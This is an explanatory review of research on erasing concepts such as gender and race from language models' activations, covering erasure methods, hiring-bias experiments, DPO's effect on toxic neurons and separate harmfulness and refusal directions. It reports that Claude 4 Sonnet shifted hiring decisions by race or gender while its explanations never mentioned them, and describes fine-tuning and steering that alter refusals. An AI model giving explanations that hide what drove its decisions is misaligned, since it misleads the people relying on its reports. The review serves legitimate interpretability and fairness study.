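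The problem here comes more from the probe than from the data. If all four kinds of people are equally common, the average woman is (0, 2) and the average man is (0, −2), so removing the difference between those averages would erase gender and leave profession untouched. But if most of the women are nurses and most of the men are engineers, the averages also differ by profession, and removing that difference would affect profession too.

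Kumar and colleagues tested their theory on INLP, which repeatedly trains a probe and removes its direction. They started with classifiers trained only on examples with a single value of the concept, which gave the classifiers no reason to use it. Removing the concept should not have changed these classifiers' accuracy. They also varied how often the task label and the concept label agreed, from 50% (no correlation) upwards.

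One task was to spot a number word in synthetic sentences, with sentence length as the concept. Accuracy eventually fell to 50%, no better than random guessing, at every level of correlation, and it fell faster when the correlation was stronger. A second task was to say whether one sentence contradicts another, with the presence of words like "never" as the concept. Accuracy fell to chance at every level except zero correlation. On two sets of tweets, with the writer's gender or race as the concept, accuracy ended below 60% whenever there was a correlation.

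Stopping the removal early didn't avoid the problem. Kumar and colleagues tested the classifier on the synthetic sentences, with the labels agreeing 80% of the time, at the point where its accuracy began to drop. Changing the length of a sentence now moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25%, more than before any removal. The classifier hadn't used the concept before the edit, but depended on it afterward. Adversarial removal, which trains the representation against a probe, reduced the reliance on negation words without eliminating it, and made no significant difference on the tweets.

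These classifiers had never used the concept, so, as with Gemma-3 after zeroing, the damage isn't evidence that they needed it. If a model recognises less sexism after an edit, it may have needed the information about gender, or the edit may have removed features of sexism that were correlated with gender in the data used to find the direction.

### Measuring entanglement by editing

Another way to measure entanglement is to erase one concept and see how well a probe can still read another. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, did this for gender and profession in BERT, using the biographies from Bias in Bios. Erasing gender with LEACE barely changed a probe's error rate on profession, from 25.3% to 26.5%, but erasing profession raised the error rate on gender from 0.9% to 15.1%. Cosine similarity can't capture this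 difference because it is the same in both directions. Naowarat and colleagues attribute the difference largely to how many dimensions each concept takes up. Gender, with two labels, takes up one dimension here, while the 28 professions take up many more, and those are more likely to include something about gender.

They also found that gender has no unique direction in BERT. A probe could identify gender 99% of the time using either the direction from an ordinary linear classifier or the one from LEACE. After they removed the classifier's direction, a new probe still scored 98.7% on what remained, whereas removing LEACE's direction reduced accuracy to 58.6%, a little above the 53.5% from always guessing the more common gender. Accuracy stayed above that baseline because LEACE's guarantee covers only the data used to fit it, and they tested on other biographies. Since several directions can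 represent gender, the angle between gender and another concept depends on which one the researcher picks.

If some of this overlap is avoidable, separating two concepts before erasing one should reduce the damage. Pont and Garth (2026) tested this in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*. To measure how much one concept interferes with another, they erase the first with LEACE and calculate what fraction of a probe's advantage over a constant guess disappears. They train a transformation of the activations to lower this interference between the unwanted concept and the task, then erase the unwanted concept.

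They scored each method by its accuracy on whichever group it served worst. On a set of bird photographs, this accuracy was 57% before erasure, 14% after LEACE alone, and 74% when they separated the concepts first. On data from Bias in Bios, the figures were 79%, 59% and 82%. Over four datasets and seven erasure methods, separation raised the score by about 22 points on average, while a linear probe could still recover a similar amount of the erased concept. Much of the damage in these tests therefore came from overlap that a different representation could avoid. Separation requires labels for both the task and the unwanted concept. Avitan (2026), in *MANCE*, instead keeps each edit within the region that natural activations occupy. He reports that this preserves more of the other information across 119 settings, including 13 language models.

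*You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026), which studies models that generate images, measures overlap between regions of activation space rather than between directions. It defines a concept's entanglement coefficient as the fraction of its region that other concepts share. From this it derives a minimum loss for an edit, either in how robustly it erases the concept or in how well it preserves the others. This minimum rises as the concept shares more of its region.

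### Isolating one attribute

These tests all measure what a probe can read. *RAVEL*, a benchmark introduced by Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), tests whether changing one attribute inside a language model changes only the corresponding part of its output. For example, the researchers run the model on the prompt "Paris is in the continent of", replace the part of the activation that supposedly holds the continent with the same part from a sentence about Tokyo, and check whether the model now answers "Asia". The Cause score is the share of cases in which the target attribute changes as intended. They then make the same replacement in a prompt about the language that people in Paris speak, where the answer should still be French. The Isolation score is the share of cases in which the other attributes stay the same. The overall score is the average of the two.

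Huang and colleagues compared methods of finding the right part of the activation in Llama2-7B, a model from 2023:

| Method | Score on new entities | Score on new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole activation | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Linear adversarial probe | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| DAS trained to isolate attributes as well | 60.1% | 65.6% |

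The first row is a baseline with no isolation. The linear adversarial probe, from *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, was designed for erasure but did only moderately well at isolating one attribute from related ones. DAS learns which part to replace by training on the replacements themselves. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a longer list of features, most of them zero, with each feature meant to represent one concept. *SAEBench* (2025) has since adopted the RAVEL test for sparse autoencoders, and *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) finds that many of their features still respond to several concepts over the same range of values.

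City attributes in RAVEL are related in different ways. A city's country determines its continent, which is a dependence in meaning. Its time zone is a good clue to its country but doesn't determine it, which is a correlation. Latitude and longitude take the same kind of number as an answer but are the least correlated of the pairs that Huang and colleagues discuss. Even so, they were among the hardest pairs to separate, as were country and language. All five methods that learned from labelled examples had trouble with the same pairs. Language and continent, however, could be separated. So people can't reliably predict from the meanings of concepts which ones a model has entangled.

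The failures don't prove that these pairs are inseparable. Huang and colleagues looked at one model and edited only the last token of each name. Attributes were also easier to isolate in the middle layers than in the early ones. The benchmark includes gender bias as an attribute of occupations, but the paper analyzes cities most closely.

### When one concept depends on another

Dependence in meaning can make erasure harmful even when every measure of overlap is zero. In the earlier example, Anna's manager keeps her off the server work. Suppose that a model has one coordinate for "woman" and a perpendicular one for "kept off technical work", each either 0 or 1, and that the two are uncorrelated in the data. The model flags a sentence as sexist when they add up to more than 1.5. The sentence about Anna scores 2, and the same sentence about a man scores 1. The midpoint edit from the previous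 section sets the "woman" coordinate to 0.5 for everyone. Both sentences then score 1.5, so no threshold can separate them, even though the cosine of zero between the coordinates would have predicted no harm.

*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) helps explain why. It argues that, in models that represent images, two concepts must be perpendicular if changing one must never affect the reading of the other. Perpendicular here means that the readout for one concept puts no weight on the other. Such a readout, like the one with the weights (0, 1.25), survives erasure. But a model that recognises sexism should take gender into account, because swapping a woman for a man should sometimes change its answer. Naowarat and colleagues make the general point in a footnote that good disentanglement isn't possible for concepts that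 are "fundamentally entangled".

Related meanings also seem to compete when a model learns them. In *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?* (2026), models were taught new concepts in groups. After training, they gave the right answer an average probability 11.6 percentage points lower for concepts taught alongside closely related ones than for concepts taught alongside loosely related ones, even when the groups had no answers in common. This gap was roughly 60% as large as in the original experiment, which hadn't controlled for shared wording. This is evidence about learning, and erasure may work differently.

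A model could still avoid the problem in Anna's case if an earlier layer had already combined the two facts and stored the verdict "sexist" along a separate direction, because flattening the "woman" coordinate afterwards would not change that verdict. But if most of the sexism in the training texts targets women, completely erasing gender would have to weaken the verdict too, just as it would have to obscure which of the hundred applicants were accepted.

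## What changes in a working model when a concept is edited out?

Many of the tests so far erase a concept from a list of numbers and pass the result to a separate classifier. The argument about blindness is about the language model itself, so testing it requires keeping the edit in place while the model runs. Researchers first ran such tests on grammar, where the effect is easy to measure.

### Removing parts of speech

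If a model relies on a concept such as part of speech, it should get noticeably worse at predicting text when that concept is removed. In 2021 Elazar and co-authors turned this idea into a method called amnesic probing. According to *LEACE*, they removed a concept from a model's activations with INLP, which repeatedly trains a probe and deletes its direction, and measured how much worse the model became at filling in missing words. Almost any edit makes a network somewhat worse, so they compared this damage with that from a control that removes the same number of directions at random. Only damage beyond the control's suggests that the model was using the concept.

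*LEACE* repeated the experiment in 2023 with 18 parts of speech, editing one layer of BERT at a time. INLP damaged BERT's predictions most at layer 6. LEACE's own edit changed them only slightly until layer 8 and damaged them most at layer 11. INLP removed far more dimensions than LEACE, so its peak damage at layer 6 may have little to do with grammar.

Linear probes detect parts of speech best in BERT's earlier layers, but BERT's predictions seem to depend on this information most at layer 11. A researcher who edits the layer with the best probe could therefore erase a concept where it hardly affects predictions, and wrongly conclude that the model doesn't rely on it.

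The same paper then used concept scrubbing to erase parts of speech at every layer of seven language models from Meta's LLaMA and EleutherAI's Pythia families. The table gives the bits each model needed per byte of text, where lower is better. The last column is for a predictor that uses only how often each token occurs.

| Model | No edit | Random directions removed | Parts of speech removed | Token frequencies only |
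|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

Raising 2 to the power of these figures gives the perplexity, which is in effect the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between. Erasing part-of-speech information raised LLaMA 7B's perplexity per byte from 1.6 to 3.3. Removing random directions had almost no effect, so the models seem to rely heavily on parts of speech.

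It is harder to say how heavily the models depend on grammar. *LEACE* also tested an older erasure method, SAL, which raised LLaMA 7B's loss to 3.24 bits, and notes that using SAL alone would have led to an overestimate. The LEACE figures are probably too high as well. Three of the Pythia models did worse than the predictor that ignores context, and losing grammar shouldn't be enough to cause that, because a predictor without grammar can still use token frequencies. The later layers were never trained on activations like these, either before or after the edit.

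The random control is also weaker than it looks, because it matches the number of directions but not how much of the activation lies along them. In BERT's 768 dimensions, 18 random directions account for an average of 2.3% of an activation's squared length, and the directions that separate nouns from verbs may account for far more.

All these models are old now, and part of speech is an unusually broad concept. Race and gender are relevant to far fewer words, so removing them should do less harm to a model's predictions overall. *LEACE* calls for experiments on how models behave when narrower concepts are removed. Predicting text is also a different ability from reasoning about grammar, and these experiments didn't test whether an edited model could identify the verb in a sentence.

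### Hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks tested narrower concepts on a task that companies already give to language models, screening job applicants. Each model read a job description and a CV and decided whether to interview the candidate. They used 111 real CVs from information technology and changed only the names and pronouns, so the same CV might come from Tamika Williams in one prompt and Todd Baker in another. Every prompt also included one of four instructions against bias, such as a reminder that discrimination is illegal.

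In this simple version, the gap in interview rates between Black and White candidates was below 2 percentage points in all four open models. The researchers then made the prompts more realistic by adding a company's name, its locations and text about its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details in the prompt, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. Three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The largest gaps were about 12 points when averaged over the four instructions, and up to 15 points with a single instruction.

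Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. The gaps in the commercial models stayed about the same after the researchers deleted the phrases about diversity in Meta's text that might have explained this pattern.

None of this showed in the models' explanations. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs depending on the candidate's race or gender, and none of its explanations mentioned either. When one of these CVs carried the name Tamika Williams, it praised the candidate's military background as a sign of discipline, but when the name was Todd Baker, it worried that the same background might not suit Meta's culture. So a model can use a group label in a decision without revealing it in the explanation.

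Karvonen and Marks then applied their midpoint edit for race and gender to the four open models. The gaps typically fell below 1 point and always stayed below 2.5. This is more impressive because they found the directions in short synthetic texts about decisions such as granting credit, not in the CVs used for the test.

The edit also worked when no name indicated the candidate's race. The researchers anonymised the CVs and added one line saying that the candidate belonged to a particular college's alumni technology network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or mostly White with roughly similar standing in the same two cities (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, and the edit removed most of the difference. The researchers acknowledge that a college can signal things other than race, but they consider the edit's success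 their best evidence that race was involved, because the direction came from texts that had nothing to do with colleges.

This result supports using the edit to make hiring fairer, but it should worry anyone who wants to use the same model as an auditor. Suppose a company rejects every applicant from Howard and says they were a poor cultural fit. An auditor has to connect Howard with race to see the problem, and the edit seems to weaken the effect of that connection.

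### What the general scores leave open

To check for side effects, Karvonen and Marks gave the models MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They also compared the overall interview rates before and after the edit. The rates in this table come from the realistic prompts.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Interview rate before | Interview rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92% | 79.82% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
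| Gemma-2 27B | 75.67% | 75.19% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.29% | 76.18% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.19% | 69.48% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

The losses on MMLU are small except for Gemma-3 12B. Plain zeroing had already broken the Gemma-3 models, and the researchers suggest that these models are more sensitive because their activations are exceptionally large.

With the simple prompts, no model's interview rate changed by more than 1.8 points. With the realistic prompts, Gemma-3 12B's rate rose by 13.5 points. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to correcting the bias, but that can't fully explain this rise. If two groups of equal size end up with a common rate between their old ones, closing a 12-point gap moves the average by at most 6 points. Closing gaps of that size for both race and gender would move it by at most 12 points, so the edit probably also made this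 model more lenient towards everyone.

None of these tests measures whether an edited model can still recognise discrimination, and MMLU can't substitute for one that does. Suppose one MMLU question in a hundred depends on noticing that someone is treating a group unfairly, and the edit lowers a model's accuracy on those questions from 80% to 25%, the level expected from guessing. Its total score would fall by only 0.55 points, about what Gemma-2 27B lost, so a model could lose this ability with little change in its score. Gemma-3 12B's larger loss doesn't show that it lost the ability either, since the drop could come from questions about chemistry.

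A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could apply the edit, give the model memos like the one about Anna, and ask whether anything in them is unfair. Only some of the memos would state that the employee is a woman. The researchers could then compare the results with those from a matching set of memos about religious prejudice.

### An edit that depends on the format of the prompt

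Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, had less success getting an edit to work across prompts. They gave invented profiles of university and job applicants to two small models, Gemma 2B Instruct and Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. Each profile listed a few qualifications and a name that suggested the applicant was Asian, Black, Latino or White. Gemma admitted 62% of the applicants with White names to university and 50% of those with Black names.

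Instructions to be fair didn't help. When the prompt said not to discriminate, Gemma became more biased in both tasks. Several other wordings led it to reject nearly everyone, while Llama accepted nearly everyone under most of them.

Nguyen and Tan then looked for a race subspace, a set of directions that together encode the applicant's race. They used distributed alignment search, the method that best isolated attributes in RAVEL. If the search has found the right part of an activation, copying that part from one applicant to another should change the decision in the same way as changing the name. In Gemma, it did so about 85% of the time at the best layer for each task, with a subspace of 500 dimensions out of 2,048.

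The researchers edited the subspace in two ways, always at a single layer and only for the last token of the prompt. One edit replaced the subspace's contents with their average over applicants of all races, and the other deleted them. To measure bias, they gave the same profile each of the four races and calculated how much the decisions varied, on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 50 (two races always accepted and two always rejected).

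| Edit to Gemma | Bias in admissions | Change in acceptance rate, in points | Bias in hiring | Change in acceptance rate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.54 | 0 | 8.55 | 0 |
| Average the race subspace | 5.75 | +5.00 | 5.31 | +2.31 |
| Delete the race subspace | 2.60 | +7.56 | 0.00 | −64.38 |
| Delete a random subspace | 0.00 | −55.38 | 0.00 | −64.38 |

Averaging reduced the bias by 57% in admissions and almost 38% in hiring. The bias scores of zero all came from cases where Gemma had rejected every applicant, so a bias score means little without the acceptance rate. The random deletion suggests that deleting any 500 dimensions at that layer may be enough to break Gemma, so these results don't show that it must represent race to make hiring decisions.

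The researchers next applied the subspace from the admissions task in other settings. Some concepts seem to work the same way in every context. Nguyen and Tan mention a 2024 version of Claude in which Anthropic activated features for the Golden Gate Bridge, so that it brought up the bridge in every conversation. Race was less consistent in Gemma. Averaging the admissions subspace reduced bias in hiring from 7.28 to 2.67. But when the same admissions profiles came as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph, averaging cut the acceptance rate by 37 points, and no group's rate was above 6% afterwards.

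When the applicant's race was stated outright, Gemma accepted only 19% of White applicants and between 57% and 71% of the others, although it had favoured White applicants when it had to infer race from names. Averaging the subspace reduced the bias from 22.32 to 4.83. Averaging the entire activation reduced it almost as much, to 5.05, so this is poor evidence that the subspace held the stated race. In Llama, averaging reduced bias in admissions by 32% but didn't work for hiring, and the subspace didn't transfer to any new setting.

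Three differences may explain why the edit by Karvonen and Marks generalised so much better. They edited every layer and token, so the information had fewer ways around the edit. Their models were also several times larger. Finally, they moved activations to a midpoint along one direction for each concept, which disturbs a model less than changing hundreds of dimensions. No experiment has separated these explanations.

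Because the edit transfers poorly, fairer decisions in one format aren't evidence that the concept of race was erased. Nguyen and Tan explain that reducing bias only requires disturbing part of the race subspace, while swapping one race for another requires getting all of it right. An edited model could make fair admissions decisions and still use race when answering another prompt. If that model recognised racism, this would not refute the strong version of the argument about blindness, because the concept was never fully removed.

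### When a lower bias score means less recognition

Some measures of bias can improve because a model has stopped identifying a group at all. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, gave eight open models a set of sentences and asked which gender each sentence indicated. Most of the sentences originally contained gender-defining words. The researchers replaced these with neutral words in half of the set, leaving only hints such as stereotyped traits.

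Cyberey and colleagues find a gender direction using the model's own answers instead of human labels. They score each sentence by the probability that the model answers with a female word minus the probability that it answers with a male one. They then compare the activations for female-scoring and male-scoring sentences, weighting sentences with stronger scores more heavily and measuring all activations relative to the average for neutral sentences. Finally, they remove the activations' variation along this direction at one layer.

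The overall bias score is the root mean square of the sentence scores, so 0 means that the model never leans either way. It fell in all eight models, from 0.65 to 0.02 in Mistral-Nemo-12B but only from 0.63 to 0.37 in OLMo-2-7B. The usual method, which uses the difference between group averages, did worse in most models. In Llama-3.1-8B it reduced the score from 0.65 to 0.60, while the new method reduced it to 0.32. If an experiment uses the usual method and shows no loss of recognition, the reason may be that most of the gender signal is still in place.

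But if a sentence is plainly about a woman, "female" is the right answer, and the bias score counts it as bias just as it counts a guess from a stereotype. If even a tenth of the sentences had kept a score of 0.5, the bias score for Mistral-Nemo couldn't have fallen below 0.16. It fell to 0.02, so the edited model must have lost nearly all of its preference for the right answer as well. The edited model therefore fails the closest thing to a test of recognition in any of these experiments on language models.

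This isn't a mistake under Cyberey and colleagues' definition of gender bias, which covers any difference in predictions that comes from the model's concepts of femininity and masculinity, harmful or not. They aimed to control the gender signal, and in Mistral-Nemo they clearly did. The published version, *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs*, reports that the method also works for racial bias.

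The result supports only part of the blindness argument. The edit in Mistral-Nemo acts at layer 37, near the end of the model, so the earlier layers still encode gender and may already have used it. The model may have recognised the woman in the sentence but been unable to report her gender, which would be closer to suppression than to erasure. The task also tests gender recognition, and recognising sexism takes more than that. One could tell these possibilities apart by asking the edited model whether the person in the sentence was treated fairly, without asking for the person's gender.

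### Effects on other concepts

Editing out one concept can also change how a model treats others. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) measured this for race, gender, religion and profession in ten models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters. They tried four techniques: flattening a bias direction in the second-to-last layer, doing the same in each of the last five layers, changing some of the model's weights with BiasEdit, and putting an instruction in the prompt.

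They measured the results with StereoSet, an existing set of test items. It gives a model a sentence such as "My neighbor is Hispanic" and compares the probabilities of three continuations. One is a stereotype (he doesn't speak English), one goes against it (he went to college and is a teacher), and one is an unrelated remark about dogs. The stereotype score S is the percentage of items on which the model prefers the stereotype to its opposite, so the ideal is 50. The language score L is the percentage on which it prefers at least one of the two relevant continuations to the unrelated one. The overall score combines them:

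L × min(S, 100 − S) / 50

A model with L = 90 and S = 60 scores 72. If an edit improves S to 55 but reduces L to 80, the model still scores 72, because the reduction in bias offsets the loss of coherence.

Each of the 160 runs targeted one kind of bias in one model. The overall score for the targeted bias improved significantly in only 20.6% of the runs. The score for an untargeted bias got significantly worse in 31.5% of cases. For example, targeting race lowered the overall score for race by 1.70 points on average, and for profession by 3.20. Smaller models generally lost more coherence.

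Chand and colleagues attribute the spill-over to entanglement between concepts. This is plausible, but they don't compare their edits with the removal of random directions, so some of the harm could be general damage that any edit causes. An instruction in the prompt doesn't remove a direction, so its side effects need another explanation.

The two flattening techniques may also have removed the wrong thing. The researchers found each bias direction in a model's final layer but also removed it from earlier layers, where the same concept may lie along a different direction. This may help explain why flattening the second-to-last layer reduced the targeted stereotype score in only 35% of runs, compared with 72.5% for BiasEdit. Religion showed the largest side effects, both good and bad, but it has only 78 items, so one changed answer moves its stereotype score by 1.3 points. The researchers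 acknowledge that this could exaggerate the effects.

The stereotype score doesn't measure whether a model can recognise stereotypes. A model could score 50 because it can identify the stereotypical continuation but doesn't favour it, or because it can no longer tell the two continuations apart. Someone who wants a fair chatbot may accept either model, but only the first could help a teacher find stereotypes in a textbook.

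Anthropic's 2024 study *Evaluating Feature Steering* found side effects with a different kind of edit. Researchers took features related to social bias from a sparse autoencoder and turned them up or down in Claude 3 Sonnet. Moderate steering could change the model's bias scores without much harm to its general abilities, but stronger steering damaged those abilities. The text that activated a feature did not always predict the feature's effects. For example, features that seemed to be about gender bias also affected age bias. The study is two years old and Anthropic has since replaced the model, but the same problem could arise for anyone who picks a feature by its label and edits it.

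Damage to related concepts is easier to see in models that generate images, because one can look at the pictures. In *EMMA*, Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025) tested five erasure methods on versions of Stable Diffusion, with 206 concepts including objects, artists' styles and company logos. One method, MACE, kept an erased object out of 98.6% of the pictures when the prompt named it, but out of only 70.5% when the prompt described it at length without the name. The edited model drew unrelated objects correctly 91.6% of the time and similar ones 79.4% of the time, compared with about 94% for both before the edit. A model that has lost "bicycle", for example, may have trouble with motorbikes. So an edit can fail to remove a concept fully and still damage similar ones.

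## Does a model trained not to express something still recognise it?

In alignment training, developers reward some outputs over others, which adjusts the model's weights until it produces more of the preferred ones, without singling out a direction to remove. A model that stops writing insults after this training may have lost its representation of them, or it may only have learned not to write them. Its output could look the same either way, so researchers have had to examine the model's internals.

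### Toxic components that survive training

Lee, Bai and colleagues did this for GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024). Each of the model's 24 layers has 4,096 neurons. Each neuron compares the activation with a fixed list of numbers called its key. The closer the match, the more strongly the neuron adds a second fixed list, called its value, to the activation. This makes certain words more likely to come next.

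To find the neurons behind toxic text, the researchers trained a probe on about 560,000 online comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. The probe was right 94% of the time. They then looked for neurons whose value vectors were closest to the probe's direction, and found that many of these vectors promoted swear words and insults. To test their effect, the researchers gave the model 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke very toxic replies and used an automated tool to rate its toxicity from 0 to 1. Subtracting one of these vectors from the last layer's activations lowered the model's score from 0.453 to 0.305.

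Next they trained the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common alignment training method. DPO takes two continuations of the same text and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other, while discouraging large changes to the model. Here the preferred continuation was the non-toxic one, and the toxicity score fell to 0.208.

Training had barely changed the toxic neurons' keys and values, or any other weights in the model (the cosine between old and new was above 0.99 throughout). But the toxic neurons now responded less, because tiny changes in many earlier neurons had added up to a shift in the activations, which no longer matched the toxic keys so well. For example, a neuron that responds when the first number in an activation is positive will respond to (0.2, 3). If training shifts that activation to (−0.1, 3), the neuron does almost nothing, although the neuron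 itself hasn't changed. When the researchers made a few of the toxic neurons more responsive, the score went back up to 0.458, about where it had started.

So DPO had bypassed these components without removing them. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) later found that reducing the activity of toxic neurons accounts for only a small part of DPO's effect. They studied GPT-2 medium and three larger models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B). In each original model, they set the 256 most toxic neurons to their post-DPO activity levels and changed nothing else. This achieved 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity in GPT-2, 17% in Mistral, and about 3% in Llama and Gemma.

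The rest came from small changes spread over all the neurons. Slightly more than half of the neurons now pushed less towards toxicity, and the others pushed more. Some of the changes that reduced toxicity were in neurons that push away from it, which had become more active. When Yang and colleagues copied over only the changes that reduced toxicity, it fell further than under DPO in two models and nearly as far in the other two. They agree with Lee and colleagues that the weights hardly change, and conclude that the harmful capabilities are "merely thinly masked".

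Neither experiment tested whether the trained model could recognise an insult. The surviving neurons help to write toxic words, so they are evidence about what the model could express, and a model might be able to produce an insult without being able to identify one. The model's avoidance of toxic words doesn't show that it detects toxicity either. Lee and colleagues found that the activations shifted in much the same way from one prompt to the next, and a uniform shift away from toxic words would make a model politer without requiring it to detect anything.

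### Less biased answers from more biased representations

In an earlier paper, *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) found that training a model to stop relying on a bias made that bias easier to find inside it. "Bias" here means a shortcut in a dataset, a superficial pattern that happens to predict the right answer, and has nothing to do with prejudice.

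One of their tasks was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In the usual training data, a second sentence that uses only words from the first usually does follow. A model can learn this shortcut and do well without understanding either sentence. It will then wrongly label "The manager thanked the nurse" as following from "The nurse thanked the manager."

The debiasing methods in the study use a weak model to identify examples that the shortcut can solve, and make the main model learn less from them. One method multiplies the main model's loss on each example by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the weak model assigns to the right answer and γ controls the strength of the debiasing. With γ = 2, the loss is multiplied by 0.01 when p is 0.9 and by 0.81 when p is 0.1.

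Mendelson and Belinkov trained versions of BERT with and without debiasing. They trained linear probes to tell from a model's activations whether a pair of sentences fitted the shortcut. They measured how easily a probe could do this by dividing the number of bits needed to transmit the correct labels without any help by the number needed with the help of a probe that learns as it goes. A result of 1 means the activations are no help, and higher numbers mean the information is easier to extract. The table gives the results for word overlap on MNLI, one of their datasets. The last column is the model's accuracy on examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

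| Version of BERT | Ease of extraction | Probe accuracy | Accuracy where the shortcut fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.4 | 59.7% | – |
| Before training on the task | 1.9 | 77.4% | – |
| Ordinary training | 3.2 | 88.8% | 38.9% |
| Debiased, lowest ease of extraction | 3.6 | 90.9% | 63.5% |
| Debiased, highest ease of extraction | 4.9 | 93.0% | 74.0% |

All eight debiased versions relied less on the shortcut than the ordinary version did, but the shortcut was easier to extract from them. Increasing γ made it easier still. Nine other properties of the sentences, such as tense, were about as easy to extract as before, so debiasing didn't make everything easier to extract.

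Two methods didn't fit this pattern on another dataset, SNLI, where they reduced reliance on word overlap and also made the overlap slightly harder to extract. Across seven combinations of shortcut and dataset, the shortcut was usually easiest to extract from the models that relied on it least, but this relationship was reversed in one combination. Each of these comparisons used only six to eight models.

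Mendelson and Belinkov don't establish why this happens. One plausible explanation is that a model has to detect when two sentences share words in order to handle such pairs more cautiously. Mendelson and Belinkov think the result could be alarming if it extends to social bias, because prejudice might remain hidden in the model. It would be good news where blindness is concerned, since the debiased model would still have the information it needs to recognise a stereotype. But the result may not extend to social bias, because word overlap is visible in the text and gender often isn't.

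### Presence and use

A successful probe shows that information can be extracted from a model's activations, but the model may never use it. Suppose an activation holds two numbers, one for gender and one for skill, and the model decides whom to hire by multiplying gender by 0 and skill by 1 and adding the results. A probe with weights of 1 for gender and 0 for skill will read gender perfectly, yet changing the gender number will never change a decision.

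Activations can contain plenty of information that no later layer uses, such as the leftovers from earlier processing mentioned in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models. A probe also learns from labelled examples, and *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns that researchers can credit a model with knowledge that the probe acquired from this training. The risk grows with the complexity of the probe, so many researchers prefer linear ones, according to *Probing Classifiers* (2021).

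Even a linear probe can detect features that the model doesn't use, as the one in the hiring example does. *Language Models as Models of Language* therefore treats probing as evidence of correlation only.

To show that a model uses some information, researchers have to change that information and see how the model's behaviour changes, as in the experiments that removed parts of speech. Mendelson and Belinkov didn't do this, but their models still illustrate the difference between containing information and using it. Their probes read the same activations from which BERT produces its answers. Debiasing made the shortcut easier to find in those activations, even though BERT's answers followed it less.

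### Judging harm and refusing

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a chatbot represents the harmfulness of a request separately from its decision to refuse, and whether it uses that representation. The experiments used the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B.

Models usually refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so the researchers separated harm from refusal by studying mistakes, when a model accepts a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. They compared the activations for these mistakes with the averages for harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it accepted. They made the comparison at the last token of the request and at the last of the fixed markers that chat software adds after it. At the end of the request, the activations for mistakes mostly resembled those for requests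 that were equally harmful or harmless. At the last marker, they resembled those for requests that the model had answered in the same way.

The researchers took a harmfulness direction from the first point and a refusal direction from the second. In Llama 2, the average cosine between the two was about 0.1, which is weak evidence in a space with so many dimensions. But steering harmless requests along either direction could make a model refuse them. At the most effective layers in Llama 3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals 94% of the time and the refusal direction 100%. The harmfulness direction worked much less well in the other two models.

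To separate the two, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, such as how to kill the lights in a room, the right answer is "No", which is also a word of refusal. Steering along the refusal direction generally left this answer unchanged, while steering along the harmfulness direction changed it to "Certainly". The harmfulness direction had also made models refuse when they were given the request alone, so it can't just push them towards agreeing or refusing. It seems to change the model's judgement of the request, which the model then uses in its answer.

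This is a real test of recognition, and it shows that a judgement of harm can persist when refusal does not. How often it persists depends on the model. The researchers classified requests by whether their activations at the end of the request were closer to those of harmful or harmless ones:

| Model | Harmful requests it accepted that still registered as harmful | Harmless requests it refused that still registered as harmless |
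|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 93.9% | 100.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.3% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2 7B | 54.6% | 91.6% |

In both Llama 3 and Qwen2, more than 40% of the accepted harmful requests registered as harmless, so the model may have failed to recognise the harm in those cases. These percentages also come from reading activations, not from asking the model. In another test, Zhao and colleagues trained a model further until it accepted harmful requests, but its internal measure of their harmfulness barely changed.

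Alignment training probably preserves recognition of harmfulness better than recognition of some other concepts. A model can't refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones unless it can tell them apart, so training it to do this favours keeping the concept. Training a model to leave race out of its answers may not favour keeping the concept of race in the same way.

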